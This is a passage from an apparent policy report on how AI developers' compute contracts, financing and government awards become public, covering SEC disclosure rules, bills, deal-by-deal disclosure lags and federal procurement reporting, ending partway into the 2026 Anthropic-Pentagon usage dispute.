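OpenAI had submitted its own draft to the SEC by 8 June (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). By 5 December the SEC had held it for at least 180 days, already longer than it held Anthropic's.

### How companies came to stay private

De Fontenay's *The Deregulation of Private Capital and the Decline of the Public Company* (2017) describes the original system as a bargain. Companies that accepted public disclosure gained the exclusive right to raise money from the general public. Because private money was scarce, most companies that wanted to grow very large had to accept. Regulators and Congress then made private money plentiful. In 1982 Regulation D let companies raise unlimited sums from accredited investors. In 1990 the SEC made it easier for large institutions to trade private securities with each other. In 1996 Congress stopped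 states from reviewing most Regulation D offerings and let private funds take many more wealthy investors. The JOBS Act then raised the shareholder limit. Public companies still had to disclose as much as before, but they got less in return.

De Fontenay also argued that private companies benefit from what public companies disclose, because investors use listed companies' accounts and share prices to value private ones. OpenAI and its investors, for example, can now read Anthropic's accounts and watch its share price, but Anthropic cannot do the same for OpenAI. De Fontenay expected this arrangement to be unstable, since each company that stays private leaves the others with less information.

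The timing supports the deregulation argument, but other things changed too. Ewens and Farre-Mensa, in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, found that the 1996 law increased the supply of private capital to older start-ups, and described the law as one of several causes of the decline in IPOs. Gao, Ritter and Zhu (2013), in *Where Have All the IPOs Gone?*, gave more weight to a change in the economy that made small companies more profitable as part of a larger company. That explains why a small software company sells itself to Google, but not how OpenAI could reach a valuation of $1.25 trillion without listing, which required very large amounts of private capital.

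Companies and funds raised $2.4 trillion through 34,553 Regulation D offerings in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Incentivizing New Ventures and Economic Strength Through Capital Formation (INVEST) Act* (2026). But excluding investment funds, public companies still raised more than private ones in the year to June 2025, $1.5 trillion compared with $840 billion.

### Should very large private companies have to report?

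*Regulating Unicorns* (Fan, 2016) calls for more disclosure from unicorns, which are private companies worth more than $1 billion. *The Breakdown of the Public-Private Divide in Securities Law* (Georgiev, 2021) argues that the legal line between public and private companies has stopped working and needs reform. In a 2021 speech, Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, focused on the shareholder count that helps determine whether a company must report publicly. Most investors now hold shares through brokers or funds, so the number of record holders is usually a poor guide to the number of real owners. Lee suggested that the SEC rewrite the counting rule to match what Congress had intended, which it could do without a new law.

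Employees, customers, communities and regulators have long relied on securities filings to understand big companies, even though the filings are written for investors. Lipton (2020), in *Not Everything Is About Investors*, proposed openly designing disclosure for these other readers, so that it would no longer depend on whether a company has public shareholders. This argument suits AI better than the investor-protection case, because the big funds that buy shares in AI developers, such as sovereign wealth funds, can demand information without the SEC's help. The investor-protection case works better for people who invest through pooled vehicles and for employees with much of their wealth in one company.

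The sceptics' first objection is cost. SEC chair Paul Atkins told Congress in February 2026 that regulation had made the path to public ownership "narrower, costlier" (quoted in Lynn 2026). He said that US exchanges had listed more than 7,800 companies in the mid-1990s and that the number had since fallen by about 40 per cent. On this view, extending the same rules to private companies would spread the problem. Georgiev replied in a July 2026 letter to the SEC that the evidence linking lower compliance costs to more public companies is "mixed at best". But that evidence is about whether lighter rules attract companies to the stock market, so it doesn't settle how heavier rules would affect companies that have stayed private.

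Critics also worry that publishing chip contracts would show a developer's rivals, some of them abroad, how much capacity it will have and when. They fear that investors might put less into young companies if growth brought expensive duties, and that founders might sell to a large company sooner to escape them. Platt, in *Unicorniphobia*, questioned whether forcing such companies to go public would make them behave any better.

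The capital objection is weakest for the largest companies. A developer that can raise $20 billion in a single round can pay lawyers to write a Form 8-K, and a high threshold would exempt ordinary start-ups. The secrecy objection is more serious, but listed developers already deal with it by redacting their filings. It would also matter less if every large developer had to publish the same things, because no single company would be at a disadvantage.

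### Bills and proposals in both directions

U.S. Senator Jack Reed's *Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act* (2022) was the most direct attempt to extend the rules. It would have required a company to register within 18 months of the end of the first financial year in which its valuation, excluding shares held by insiders, exceeded $700 million. A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least 5,000 employees would have had to register regardless of its valuation. Neither test depended on the number of shareholders. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, supported the bill partly because employees, customers and lenders would benefit as well as investors. The bill never became law.

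A narrower 2025 Senate bill, S. 3562, would require companies to report to the SEC private securities sales of $25 million or more, or $50 million over a year. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the reports would cover beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company), which Form D does not. Senators also proposed disclosure duties for certain AI companies in September 2026, and in November they proposed a bill on AI financing aimed at public companies.

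Most of the other proposals would make it easier to stay private. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Small Business Relief Act* (2026) would exclude large institutional investors from the shareholder count, including the 140 institutions in the example above and perhaps some of the pooled vehicles. A House committee approved it by 28 votes to 24 in December 2025. In January 2026, Representative Maxine Waters offered a spending-bill amendment that would have stopped the SEC from loosening the definition of "held of record" on its own.

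The INVEST Act passed the House in December 2025 by 302 votes to 123. It would widen the definition of an accredited investor, so fewer investors would count toward the 500-person limit. It would also let some venture funds have 500 investors instead of 250, with each fund still counting as one holder, and write into law the option for all companies to submit a confidential draft registration statement. A Senate bill, the ELEVATE Act, would let companies keep the draft confidential until 10 days before listing, according to PolicyRisk's *ELEVATE Act of 2026*. Under that rule, Anthropic could have waited until 9 November to publish its registration statement, two weeks later than it did.

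The SEC has moved in the same direction. According to the law firm Fenwick, it planned to propose by October 2026 simpler exemptions for private sales. On 30 September it proposed rules to give ordinary investors more access to private markets, and critics accused it of serving Wall Street (Common Dreams, *Trump SEC Accused of Letting Wall Street 'Prey On' Everyday Americans*, 2026). If more ordinary savers hold private companies through funds, the case for requiring disclosure to protect investors gets stronger, but the shareholder count barely changes.

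The SEC's plan for fewer categories of listed company could help Anthropic. Anthropic is far above the $2 billion threshold for the strictest category, but that category would also require 60 months of reporting history. Georgiev's letter gives the example of GE Vernova, an energy company with $144 billion of shares in public hands, which would move into the lighter category because it has not been reporting for long enough. By the same reasoning, Anthropic would stay in the lighter category until late 2031. Until then, it could leave risk factors out of its periodic reports. A developer would normally use that section to describe the dangers of its technology to investors.

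Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, having won both chambers in November, according to *Senate Banking Democrats Urge SEC Chair Atkins to Withdraw Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026). That improves the odds for a bill like Reed's, though President Trump could veto it. The SEC's proposals do not lapse, and the agency can adopt them without a vote in Congress.

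## How private companies' compute deals became public

OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to disclose their largest compute deals when they signed them. Some of the binding terms became public anyway because the counterparty was listed, or about to list, and published its side of the contract. In October 2026, Anthropic also published its own prospectus, along with contracts it had signed while private. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders know only the parts of its deals that mattered to shareholders of companies like Oracle and AMD, plus whatever OpenAI chose to announce.

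Developers announce many of these deals themselves. The announcements tend to give a deal's size in gigawatts of electricity the data centres can draw (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). They rarely include the full price or the terms that apply if the developer withdraws.

### What OpenAI's suppliers reported

On 30 June 2025, the cloud company Oracle filed a Form 8-K containing remarks by its chief executive, Safra Catz, to a company meeting. Catz said Oracle had signed several large cloud contracts and expected one of them to bring in more than $30 billion a year from the financial year beginning in June 2027. Oracle's total revenue in the financial year that had just ended was about $57 billion. The filing did not include the customer's name or the contract's date or length. Oracle filed under Item 7.01, which companies use to share information with all investors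 at once, so it took no position on whether Item 1.01 required it to report the contract.

Journalists soon identified the customer as OpenAI. On 22 July OpenAI announced that it would develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity with Oracle, and on 23 September it put the value of the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, twice the figure in Oracle's June filing. Outsiders could not tell whether the contract had grown, Oracle had signed another one, or the payments would start low and rise. Oracle's filing had not named the customer, and the official total came 85 days later from OpenAI, which could have disclosed only the capacity.

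The chip maker AMD disclosed its deal much faster, partly because the deal included its own shares. On 5 October 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI with up to 6 gigawatts of chips and issued OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares later at one cent each. Those shares amount to about a tenth of the company, far above the 1 per cent threshold at which a listed company must report a private sale of its shares. AMD filed its Form 8-K on 6 October.

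OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it buys more capacity and AMD's share price rises. The last stage requires a share price of $600. The public terms show that OpenAI has a strong reason to keep buying AMD's chips and that the companies planned the first gigawatt for the second half of 2026. AMD did not publish what OpenAI would pay for the chips.

CoreWeave rents out data centres full of AI chips and is small enough that a contract with OpenAI can transform it. On 10 March 2025, while preparing to list on the stock market, it announced a contract under which OpenAI would pay up to $11.9 billion, about six times CoreWeave's 2024 revenue, and receive $350 million of its shares. CoreWeave listed later that month and then reported two expansions of the contract, of up to $4 billion in May and up to $6.5 billion in September, which brought the total to about $22.4 billion. The announcements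 show how quickly OpenAI's needs grew, but because the amounts are given as "up to", it is unclear how much OpenAI is bound to pay.

### Anthropic's contract with SpaceX

On 3 May 2026, Anthropic signed a contract to rent computing from SpaceX, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis of SpaceX's filings by capefearadvisors. Both companies were private at the time. Anthropic announced the deal that month, but SpaceX disclosed the price when it published its Form S-1 on 20 May in preparation for going public.

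Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. Either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* noted that an Anthropic spokesperson then confirmed the monthly figure to Business Insider.

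The price became public after only 17 days, mainly because SpaceX happened to be about three weeks from listing. If Anthropic had signed a similar contract with xAI a year earlier, when xAI was an independent private company, no securities rule would have required either company to publish it at the time.

SEC staff also seem to have helped bring out the price. In a letter of 29 May, quoted by capefearadvisors, they referred to changes SpaceX had made after an earlier comment, including the $1.25 billion figure. They then asked what consideration SpaceX had given to filing the contract itself, citing the exhibits rule. The newsletter treats this question, which is not a ruling, as a sign that the contract was material. The contract's size is better evidence. It is worth $15 billion a year, and SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion. It is hard to see how a business could avoid being "substantially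 dependent" on a customer that size.

The contract is worth nearly $45 billion over its full term. But if either side could give 90 days' notice to end it as soon as it was signed, Anthropic committed to only the first 90 days, which capefearadvisors valued at about $3.8 billion at most, since the fee started low.

On 28 May, Elon Musk described the contract differently, as "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter", and said the short term had been SpaceX's idea. Under the prospectus's terms, as the newsletter reads them, Anthropic could have been out of SpaceX's data centres by 1 August 2026, whereas under Musk's description it would have been there until at least 28 January 2027. Neither company filed a clarification.

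Musk added that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back". Because SpaceX sold shares, the public knows that the company, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI, can withdraw some of Anthropic's capacity at three months' notice.

SpaceX listed on 12 June and has had to file Forms 8-K since then. If either side gave notice to end the deal, SpaceX would probably have to report it within four business days, and outsiders would learn of it almost three months before Anthropic lost the capacity. The newsletter regards this report as certain. But SpaceX could argue that renting out data centres is now its ordinary business, and the strength of that argument would depend on how much of its revenue still came from Anthropic.

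A week before it listed, SpaceX signed a similar contract with Google and published the main terms the same day in a supplement to its prospectus. Google would pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 chips. It could end the contract or take fewer chips if SpaceX missed the 30 September delivery deadline and did not deliver within a one-month grace period. Because the terms include the number of chips, outsiders can calculate a price of roughly $8,400 per chip per month. At that price, Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would rent about 150,000 chips, but this is a rough estimate because the two customers may be renting different chip models.

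### Deals that counterparties' filings miss

When both companies in a deal are private, neither has to report it. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a private cloud company. The public knew the $50 billion figure because Anthropic chose to release it, and could not check it against a contract.

A listed counterparty can also be so large that the contract isn't material to it. In November 2025 OpenAI and Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion cloud contract. It averages about $5.4 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Amazon's 2024 sales, so it is hard to argue that Amazon had to file a Form 8-K.

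Google's contract to rent chips from SpaceX is worth $11 billion a year, which equals 59 per cent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue but less than 3 per cent of that of Google's parent, Alphabet. The public learned about the contract from SpaceX. If Google had rented the chips from Amazon or Microsoft instead, there might have been no filing. This is a serious gap in disclosure, because a single contract is least likely to be material to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are among the developers' main suppliers.

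Filings by small suppliers have made some deals public. TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that moved into data centres, filed a Form 8-K in 2026 about a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts to Anthropic, according to capefearadvisors. Much larger contracts with the big cloud companies may never appear in such a filing.

A counterparty can report a deal without naming the customer. In September 2025 Broadcom, which designs custom chips for other companies, told investors that an unnamed customer had ordered $10 billion of AI equipment. Many analysts and journalists assumed that the customer was OpenAI. In December, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, revealed that it was Anthropic, which had since ordered another $11 billion. Anyone who had relied on that assumption to estimate how fast each developer was growing would have credited the order to the wrong company.

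Accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides at least 10 per cent of its revenue, but not to name the customer. Broadcom (2026) reported on 9 June that its five largest end customers accounted for about 45 per cent of its revenue in the quarter to 3 May, without naming them. Direct sales to one distributor made up 42 per cent, a figure even less useful for identifying who ended up with the chips.

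Other deals attract wide attention before anyone has signed a binding contract. On 22 September 2025, the chip maker Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as each gigawatt came into use. Two months later, Nvidia warned in its quarterly report that it might not reach a definitive agreement. In February 2026, Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round. Someone who relied only on Forms 8-K for signed agreements would have missed the September announcement but had a more accurate idea of what the two companies had committed to.

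### What Anthropic's prospectus added

Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026 with 33 exhibits. Rijo (2026) reviewed them for the trade site PPC Land in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The exhibits include financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, a chip lease, a credit agreement, two office leases, and the trust and founder agreements that determine who controls the company.

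The Broadcom agreement is the largest financing document among them. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story. An Anthropic subsidiary owes rent on the equipment every quarter. Instead of paying all of it in cash, Anthropic can issue notes, or promises to pay later, for up to $42 billion, about a third of the total. Broadcom, or a financing partner it chooses, accepts the notes in place of rent. No cash changes hands at that point, so the headline's "lend" is slightly misleading.

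The notes carry interest of 9 per cent a year, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way and left the note outstanding for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. Notes issued during a "breach period" under the agreement carry 13 per cent interest, so the same $1 billion would grow to about $1.9 billion. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, which would make a supplier a part-owner.

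The agreement took effect on Tuesday 31 March 2026. If Anthropic had been listed and the parties had signed that day, a Form 8-K would have been due by Monday 6 April, counting Good Friday as a business day because it isn't a federal holiday. The full text would have been due with Anthropic's first-quarter report, by 11 May. Anthropic published the agreement on 26 October, 209 days after it took effect and more than five months after a listed company would have had to file it.

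Anthropic would probably have had to file that Form 8-K. An AI developer buys computing in the ordinary course of business, but issuing $42 billion of convertible notes is much harder to describe that way. The rule on private share sales might also have applied. Reuters mentioned a possible valuation of $2 trillion. At that valuation, $42 billion would buy about 2 per cent of the company, twice the reporting threshold. This is an estimate, because Anthropic blacked out several of the conversion prices.

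The amount became public a little sooner. On 1 October, 25 days before Anthropic filed publicly, Reuters reported the figures and attributed them to the prospectus, which was still confidential. That reduces the lag for the headline terms to 184 days, but nobody outside could read the agreement until 26 October.

### What Broadcom had already disclosed

Broadcom was publicly listed throughout, so it could have told the public about the notes in the spring. On 6 April, the day a report on the note agreement would have been due, it filed a Form 8-K under Item 8.01, the voluntary item. Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026) announced that Anthropic would get access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. It gave no price and did not mention the notes. Its closest reference was to discussions with "certain operational and financial partners".

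The filing disclosed that Anthropic's use of the new capacity is "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". When Anthropic (2026) announced the same partnership that month, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, called it "our most significant compute commitment to date". Both descriptions may be accurate, but an investor would read "commitment" differently after seeing the condition in the filing.

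Broadcom could also have disclosed the notes in its quarterly report of 9 June. They do not appear in the sections on commitments or subsequent events, or in Item 5, where companies put news that would otherwise need a Form 8-K. The list of exhibits also omits them, though it includes a consulting agreement with the departing finance chief and an offer letter to Amie Thuener.

The same report does describe a related deal that Broadcom had arranged the day before. The investment firm Apollo would take over contracts to buy racks of AI chips and lease the racks to a customer, and Broadcom would cover up to $29 billion of the rent if the customer failed to pay. Broadcom did not name the customer. The description fits Anthropic, whose TPU lease also runs for five years, but Broadcom designs chips for other AI companies too, including OpenAI.

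Broadcom reported a $29 billion guarantee within a day but left out a $42 billion credit arrangement for months. The rules offer a plausible explanation. Item 2.03 covers a company's own debts and guarantees, including the Apollo guarantee. Under the notes in the credit arrangement, Broadcom would be the creditor, and no item deals specifically with credit that a company gives its customers. That leaves Item 1.01, under which Broadcom could argue that selling chips on credit is ordinary business for a chip maker. It could also argue that the notes weren't yet material to it, since Anthropic didn't expect to issue any before its own listing. Both arguments are reasonable, but the result was that neither side reported the agreement.

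More of the structure became public on the day Anthropic filed. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), a new company will borrow up to $63 billion to buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Blackstone is providing the riskier part of the committed loans. Broadcom has promised to support the resale value of the equipment, up to the amount of the safer part. An outsider now has to combine this press release with Anthropic's exhibits and Broadcom's quarterly reports to understand who bears the loss if Anthropic can't pay. The new company that owns the chips may never publish its own accounts.

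### Adding up the commitments

Outsiders could use the prospectus to estimate the total Anthropic had promised to spend on computing, which Mowshowitz put at roughly $800 billion. Before it came out, they could only add up announcements, some of which gave no price and others of which overlapped.

In April Anthropic said that its annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, had passed $30 billion. Commitments of $800 billion equal about 27 years of sales at that pace, so Anthropic depends heavily on growth to meet them. Annualised revenue had more than tripled from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and the number of years will fall sharply if that growth continues.

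A single total also doesn't show how firm each commitment is. The SpaceX contract could count as nearly $45 billion or less than $4 billion, depending on whether one includes the months Anthropic can cancel. Anyone adding up contracts has to make this choice for each one, and the exit terms of OpenAI's contracts are mostly unknown.

Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements under the rule that lets companies withhold private terms that are not material. According to Rijo, the redacted terms include the price of each pod of chips, several conversion prices, the revenue targets that trigger some of Google's funding and the amounts of capacity that trigger Amazon's. A reader who knew the price per pod could convert a dollar figure into a number of chips, then estimate the size of model those chips could train. Without that price, the best substitute is the power figure.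 If the $125.2 billion lease covers the same 3.5 gigawatts that Broadcom announced in April, Anthropic will pay about $7 billion per gigawatt per year, but the companies have not confirmed that it does.

### How long each deal stayed out of view

Each lag in the table runs from the date of the agreement to the date its main financial terms first became public, or to the date the deal itself became public if the parties published no price. Where a company published only part of the deal, the last column lists what was still missing at that point.

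| Deal | Agreement | First public | Disclosure lag | Source | Withheld at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and CoreWeave, $11.9 billion | March 2025 | 10 March 2025 | At most 9 days | CoreWeave announcement | Price per chip |
| OpenAI and Oracle, over $30 billion a year | Not published | 30 June 2025 | Unknown | Oracle Form 8-K | Customer, length, total value |
| OpenAI and Nvidia, up to $100 billion | Letter of intent only | 22 September 2025 | None to measure | Joint announcement | No binding terms existed |
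| OpenAI and AMD, 6 gigawatts | 5 October 2025 | 6 October 2025 | 1 day | AMD Form 8-K | Chip prices |
| Anthropic and Broadcom, $42 billion of notes | 31 March 2026 | 1 October 2026 (press); 26 October 2026 (full text) | 184 days; 209 days | Reuters; Anthropic Form S-1 | Pod prices, several conversion prices |
| Anthropic and SpaceX, $1.25 billion a month | 3 May 2026 | 20 May 2026 | 17 days | SpaceX Form S-1 | Reduced fee for May and June |
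| Google and SpaceX, $920 million a month | 5 June 2026 | 5 June 2026 | Same day | SpaceX prospectus supplement | Reduced fee until October |
| Broadcom and Apollo, $29 billion guarantee | 8 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 1 day | Broadcom quarterly report | Customer's name |

When a listed company had a clear duty to report, the lag was a day. The Broadcom notes took about 200 days to become public, even though one party was listed, and were disclosed because the other party decided to list its shares. These eight deals aren't a fair sample because they exclude contracts that are still secret. The true average lag for private developers is therefore longer than these figures suggest.

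The Oracle row also shows that a report that looks fast may come long after the signing. Oracle may have signed the contract the day before it filed or several weeks earlier, and outsiders can't calculate the lag without a signing date.

### Using the contracts to judge safety

The delivery dates are probably the most useful part of these documents for safety oversight. Broadcom's 3.5 gigawatts will start to arrive in 2027. AMD and Anthropic announced up to 2 gigawatts in July 2026, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027, and TeraWulf's site should follow from late that year. Together these deals total almost 6 gigawatts, about six times what SpaceX had in its Colossus data centres in early 2026. The dates would give a regulator a reasonable starting point for estimating when Anthropic could train a much larger model, well over a year before the last of the capacity arrived.

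The contracts also show that Broadcom has leverage over Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults on certain payments or obligations, Broadcom's side can demand much of the remaining rent immediately, and Anthropic may lose the ability to cover it with notes. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. It warned investors that Broadcom's position as both supplier and financier creates potential conflicts of interest that could affect Anthropic's access to computing, KSL reported. AMD, another supplier, plans to take a stake in Anthropic by investing up to $5 billion.

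Some of the terms affect the pressure to release models. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic's access to the Broadcom capacity depends on commercial success. A developer that delayed a model for safety reasons could therefore lose funding and chips as well as sales. Anthropic's published safety commitments might still hold under that pressure, but outsiders can't judge how strong the pressure is, because the revenue targets are among the terms Anthropic blacked out. The pressure would be much greater if Anthropic could reach the targets only by releasing its next model on schedule than if it were already well past them.

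The largest omission is how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their capacity between training new models and running existing ones (inference). Tom Brown, Anthropic's compute chief, wrote in May that the company would use Colossus for inference, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). The company can change that plan without telling anyone. In April, Anthropic said the Broadcom capacity would serve customers and help Claude to "define the frontier of AI development", but did not say how much would go to each.

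The split between training and serving customers makes a big difference to any forecast. If Anthropic used a fifth of the 3.5 gigawatts for training, it would have 0.7 gigawatts. If it used three-fifths, it would have 2.1, enough to train a model with three times as much computing in the same time. Many AI chips can do both jobs, so a developer can move capacity between them as customer demand changes. Even if a contract specified the split, the figure would go out of date quickly unless someone kept checking it.

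"Inference" includes both answering customers' questions and running thousands of copies of a model inside the company to write code and do research on the next model. A legislator worried about AI systems speeding up their own development would want to know how much capacity goes to those internal copies. Securities rules don't specifically require companies to disclose this, because investors mostly care whether the chips earn money.

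The published terms of the SpaceX contract also do not explain how Anthropic protects its models on Colossus. To serve customers from Colossus, Anthropic has to put Claude's weights on machines that belong to the owner of a rival developer. SpaceX's investors needed to know the monthly fee and how easily Anthropic could leave. Whether SpaceX's staff could access the weights is at least as important for safety, but SpaceX could have met every disclosure rule that applied to it without disclosing this.

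## How government contracts with AI companies are disclosed

When a US agency buys an AI system, it has to report the purchase, even if the seller isn't publicly traded. Federal awards are therefore easier to find than most compute deals. OpenAI files nothing with the SEC, but the Pentagon publicly announced a $200 million agreement with the company in June 2025. The reporting rules exist to track spending, so the records show who sold what, when and for how much, but almost never what the agency may do with the model.

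### From signature to public record

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which provides for a quick announcement of large awards and a more detailed entry in a database. Under *5.303 Announcement of contract awards* (2026), contracting officers must report any award over $5.5 million in time for their agency to announce it by 5 p.m. Washington time the same day. The rule exempts some awards to small and foreign firms, and awards whose publicity would compromise national security.

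The Defense Department has its own threshold for announcing contract awards, set at $9 million by *205.303 Announcement of contract awards*. The threshold was $7.5 million until 1 October 2025, according to Redstone GCI's *DFARS Final Rule Updates Acquisition-Related Thresholds for Inflation*. The department must also tell the members of Congress whose districts an award affects.

The department doesn't count unused options toward the threshold. If it signs for $8 million of AI services with an option to buy $190 million more, it doesn't have to announce anything until it uses the option. It announces an umbrella contract, which sets the terms for later orders, once, at its estimated value, and doesn't announce individual orders until their total exceeds that estimate. Until then, the daily announcements would omit both an order for a chatbot that answers questions about pensions and an order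 for help with choosing targets.

The database entry is called a contract action report. *4.604 Responsibilities* makes the contracting officer who awarded the contract responsible for it. The officer must check the report before releasing the award and complete it in the Federal Procurement Data System within three business days afterwards, one day less than a listed company has to file a Form 8-K. The limit is 30 days for urgent and emergency purchases. Agencies must report most purchases above $15,000, and umbrella contracts of any value. Each report names the seller and gives the date, the amount committed so far, the potential total and a short description. Anyone can search the reports on sites such as USAspending.gov.

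The Defense Department completes its reports on the normal timetable but withholds them from the public and the rest of the government for 90 days after signing a contract, to reduce the risk to military operations. If it signed a $50 million contract for an AI model on Monday 1 June 2026, it would have to announce the award by 5 p.m. that day and complete the report by Thursday 4 June, but outsiders could not see the report until 30 August. If the contract were worth $8 million, the department would not have to announce it either, and a congressional aide who searched the database in July would find no record of it.

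The announcement and the database entry do not include the contract itself, and no general US rule requires agencies to publish their contracts. Changes to the permitted uses are even harder to see. If the Pentagon and a developer dropped a ban on surveillance without changing the price, the amendment would have no dollar value, so the Pentagon would not have to announce it. The database would show at most a $0 modification with a one-line description.

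### What the records leave out

Agencies don't report a contract action to the database if the required data would be classified, so an intelligence agency could buy a model without leaving a public record. More often, an agency publishes the award and keeps the sensitive part in a classified annex, so an outsider knows that the military has a contract with a developer but not what the work is.

Many AI awards also fall outside the FAR. Congress lets the Defense Department pay for research and prototypes through "other transactions", flexible agreements meant to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracting. The FAR's reporting deadlines don't apply to them. The department has a policy of recording prototype agreements in the same database, and it has included some large ones in its daily announcements, but a policy is a weaker guarantee than a regulation. When an agreement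 goes through a consortium of companies, the database may name the organisation that manages the consortium instead of the company doing the work. If the prototype succeeds, the department can award a follow-on production contract without a new competition, so the prototype stage may be the best chance outsiders have to object.

An agency can also get a model through a reseller, such as a cloud provider's marketplace or a contractor whose software includes the model, and the contract record then names the reseller instead of the developer. Anthropic, Amazon and the data company Palantir announced in November 2024 that they would offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies this way, so an agency using Claude inside Palantir's software has a contract with Palantir. US Africa Command bought access to OpenAI's tools through Microsoft's cloud contract in 2024, and the purchase became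 public because journalists obtained the paperwork.

Purchases can also go unreported because their price is low. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT and Claude for $1. It publicised both deals, but a $1 order is far below the $15,000 reporting threshold, and the price does not indicate how widely an agency uses a model or for what.

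### Asking for the contract

Someone who wants the text of a contract can request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives agencies 20 working days to decide what they will release, though they often take much longer. Agencies must also decide within 10 calendar days whether to move an urgent request to the front of the queue. The nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) told a court that when it requested records on AI in August 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because it had too few staff to search.

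An agency can withhold the parts of a contract that a FOIA exemption covers. Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, this has included information that a company keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. The SEC borrowed from this definition when it relaxed its rules on redacting contracts, so a developer can use much the same argument to keep a term out of both a securities filing and a FOIA release. The agency normally warns the company before releasing its information, and the company can sue to stop the release.

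The exemption applies more clearly to prices and technical designs than to a list of forbidden uses. It covers information the government obtained from someone else, and it is debatable whether that includes a clause both sides negotiated. A developer that advertises its limits on military use would also struggle to show that it keeps them private. Testing these arguments is slow because a requester who disagrees with the agency has to sue.

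Agencies can also refuse FOIA requests on other grounds, such as Exemption 1, which covers classified information. The statute on other transactions lets the Defense Department withhold a company's proposals, business plans and confidential technical information for five years, a long time in an industry where models go out of date within months. FOIA suits over military AI also concern matters other than contracts. In September 2026 the news organisation The War Horse sued the department for refusing to disclose how senior military officials use generative AI, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026).

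### The four defence awards of 2025

On 16 June 2025 the Defense Department listed a prototype agreement with OpenAI's public sector subsidiary in its daily contract announcements. The notice gave the agreement's value as $200 million, its expected completion date as July 2026 and its purpose as developing prototype AI capabilities for "warfighting and enterprise domains". It also disclosed that the department was committing about $2 million at the start.

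On 14 July the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced similar awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. With OpenAI's award, the Pentagon had agreed to spend up to $800 million on frontier AI, though a newspaper reader could reasonably have taken that maximum for actual spending. The first payment to OpenAI suggests that actual spending can be far lower.

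Outsiders quickly learned from the notices which companies had agreements, their maximum value and their general purpose. The notices did not list the permitted uses, and neither the department nor the companies published the agreements. OpenAI announced that all uses had to be consistent with its usage policies. This gave the public some information about permitted uses, but a company can change its usage policies. OpenAI's policies banned military use until January 2024, when the company removed the ban without announcing it.

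More about Anthropic's terms came out only because of a public argument. On 26 February 2026, 227 days after the July announcement, its chief executive disclosed that its contracts with the department had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The press had reported on the disagreement in January.

### The 2026 dispute

Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, were negotiating over how the Pentagon could use Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic supported nearly all military uses, including intelligence analysis and operational planning. But it wanted limits because it thought AI could assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a full picture of anyone's life, and that frontier models were too unreliable to select and attack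 targets without a human. Amodei said the department would only contract with companies that accepted "any lawful use" and had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, label it a supply chain risk, and force it to drop the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry.

The department denied that it wanted to do either of the things Anthropic feared. Common Dreams reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department was asking to use the model "for all lawful purposes" and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. On this view, elected officials and the law set the limits on military force, and a supplier that can veto lawful uses might do so in the middle of an operation.

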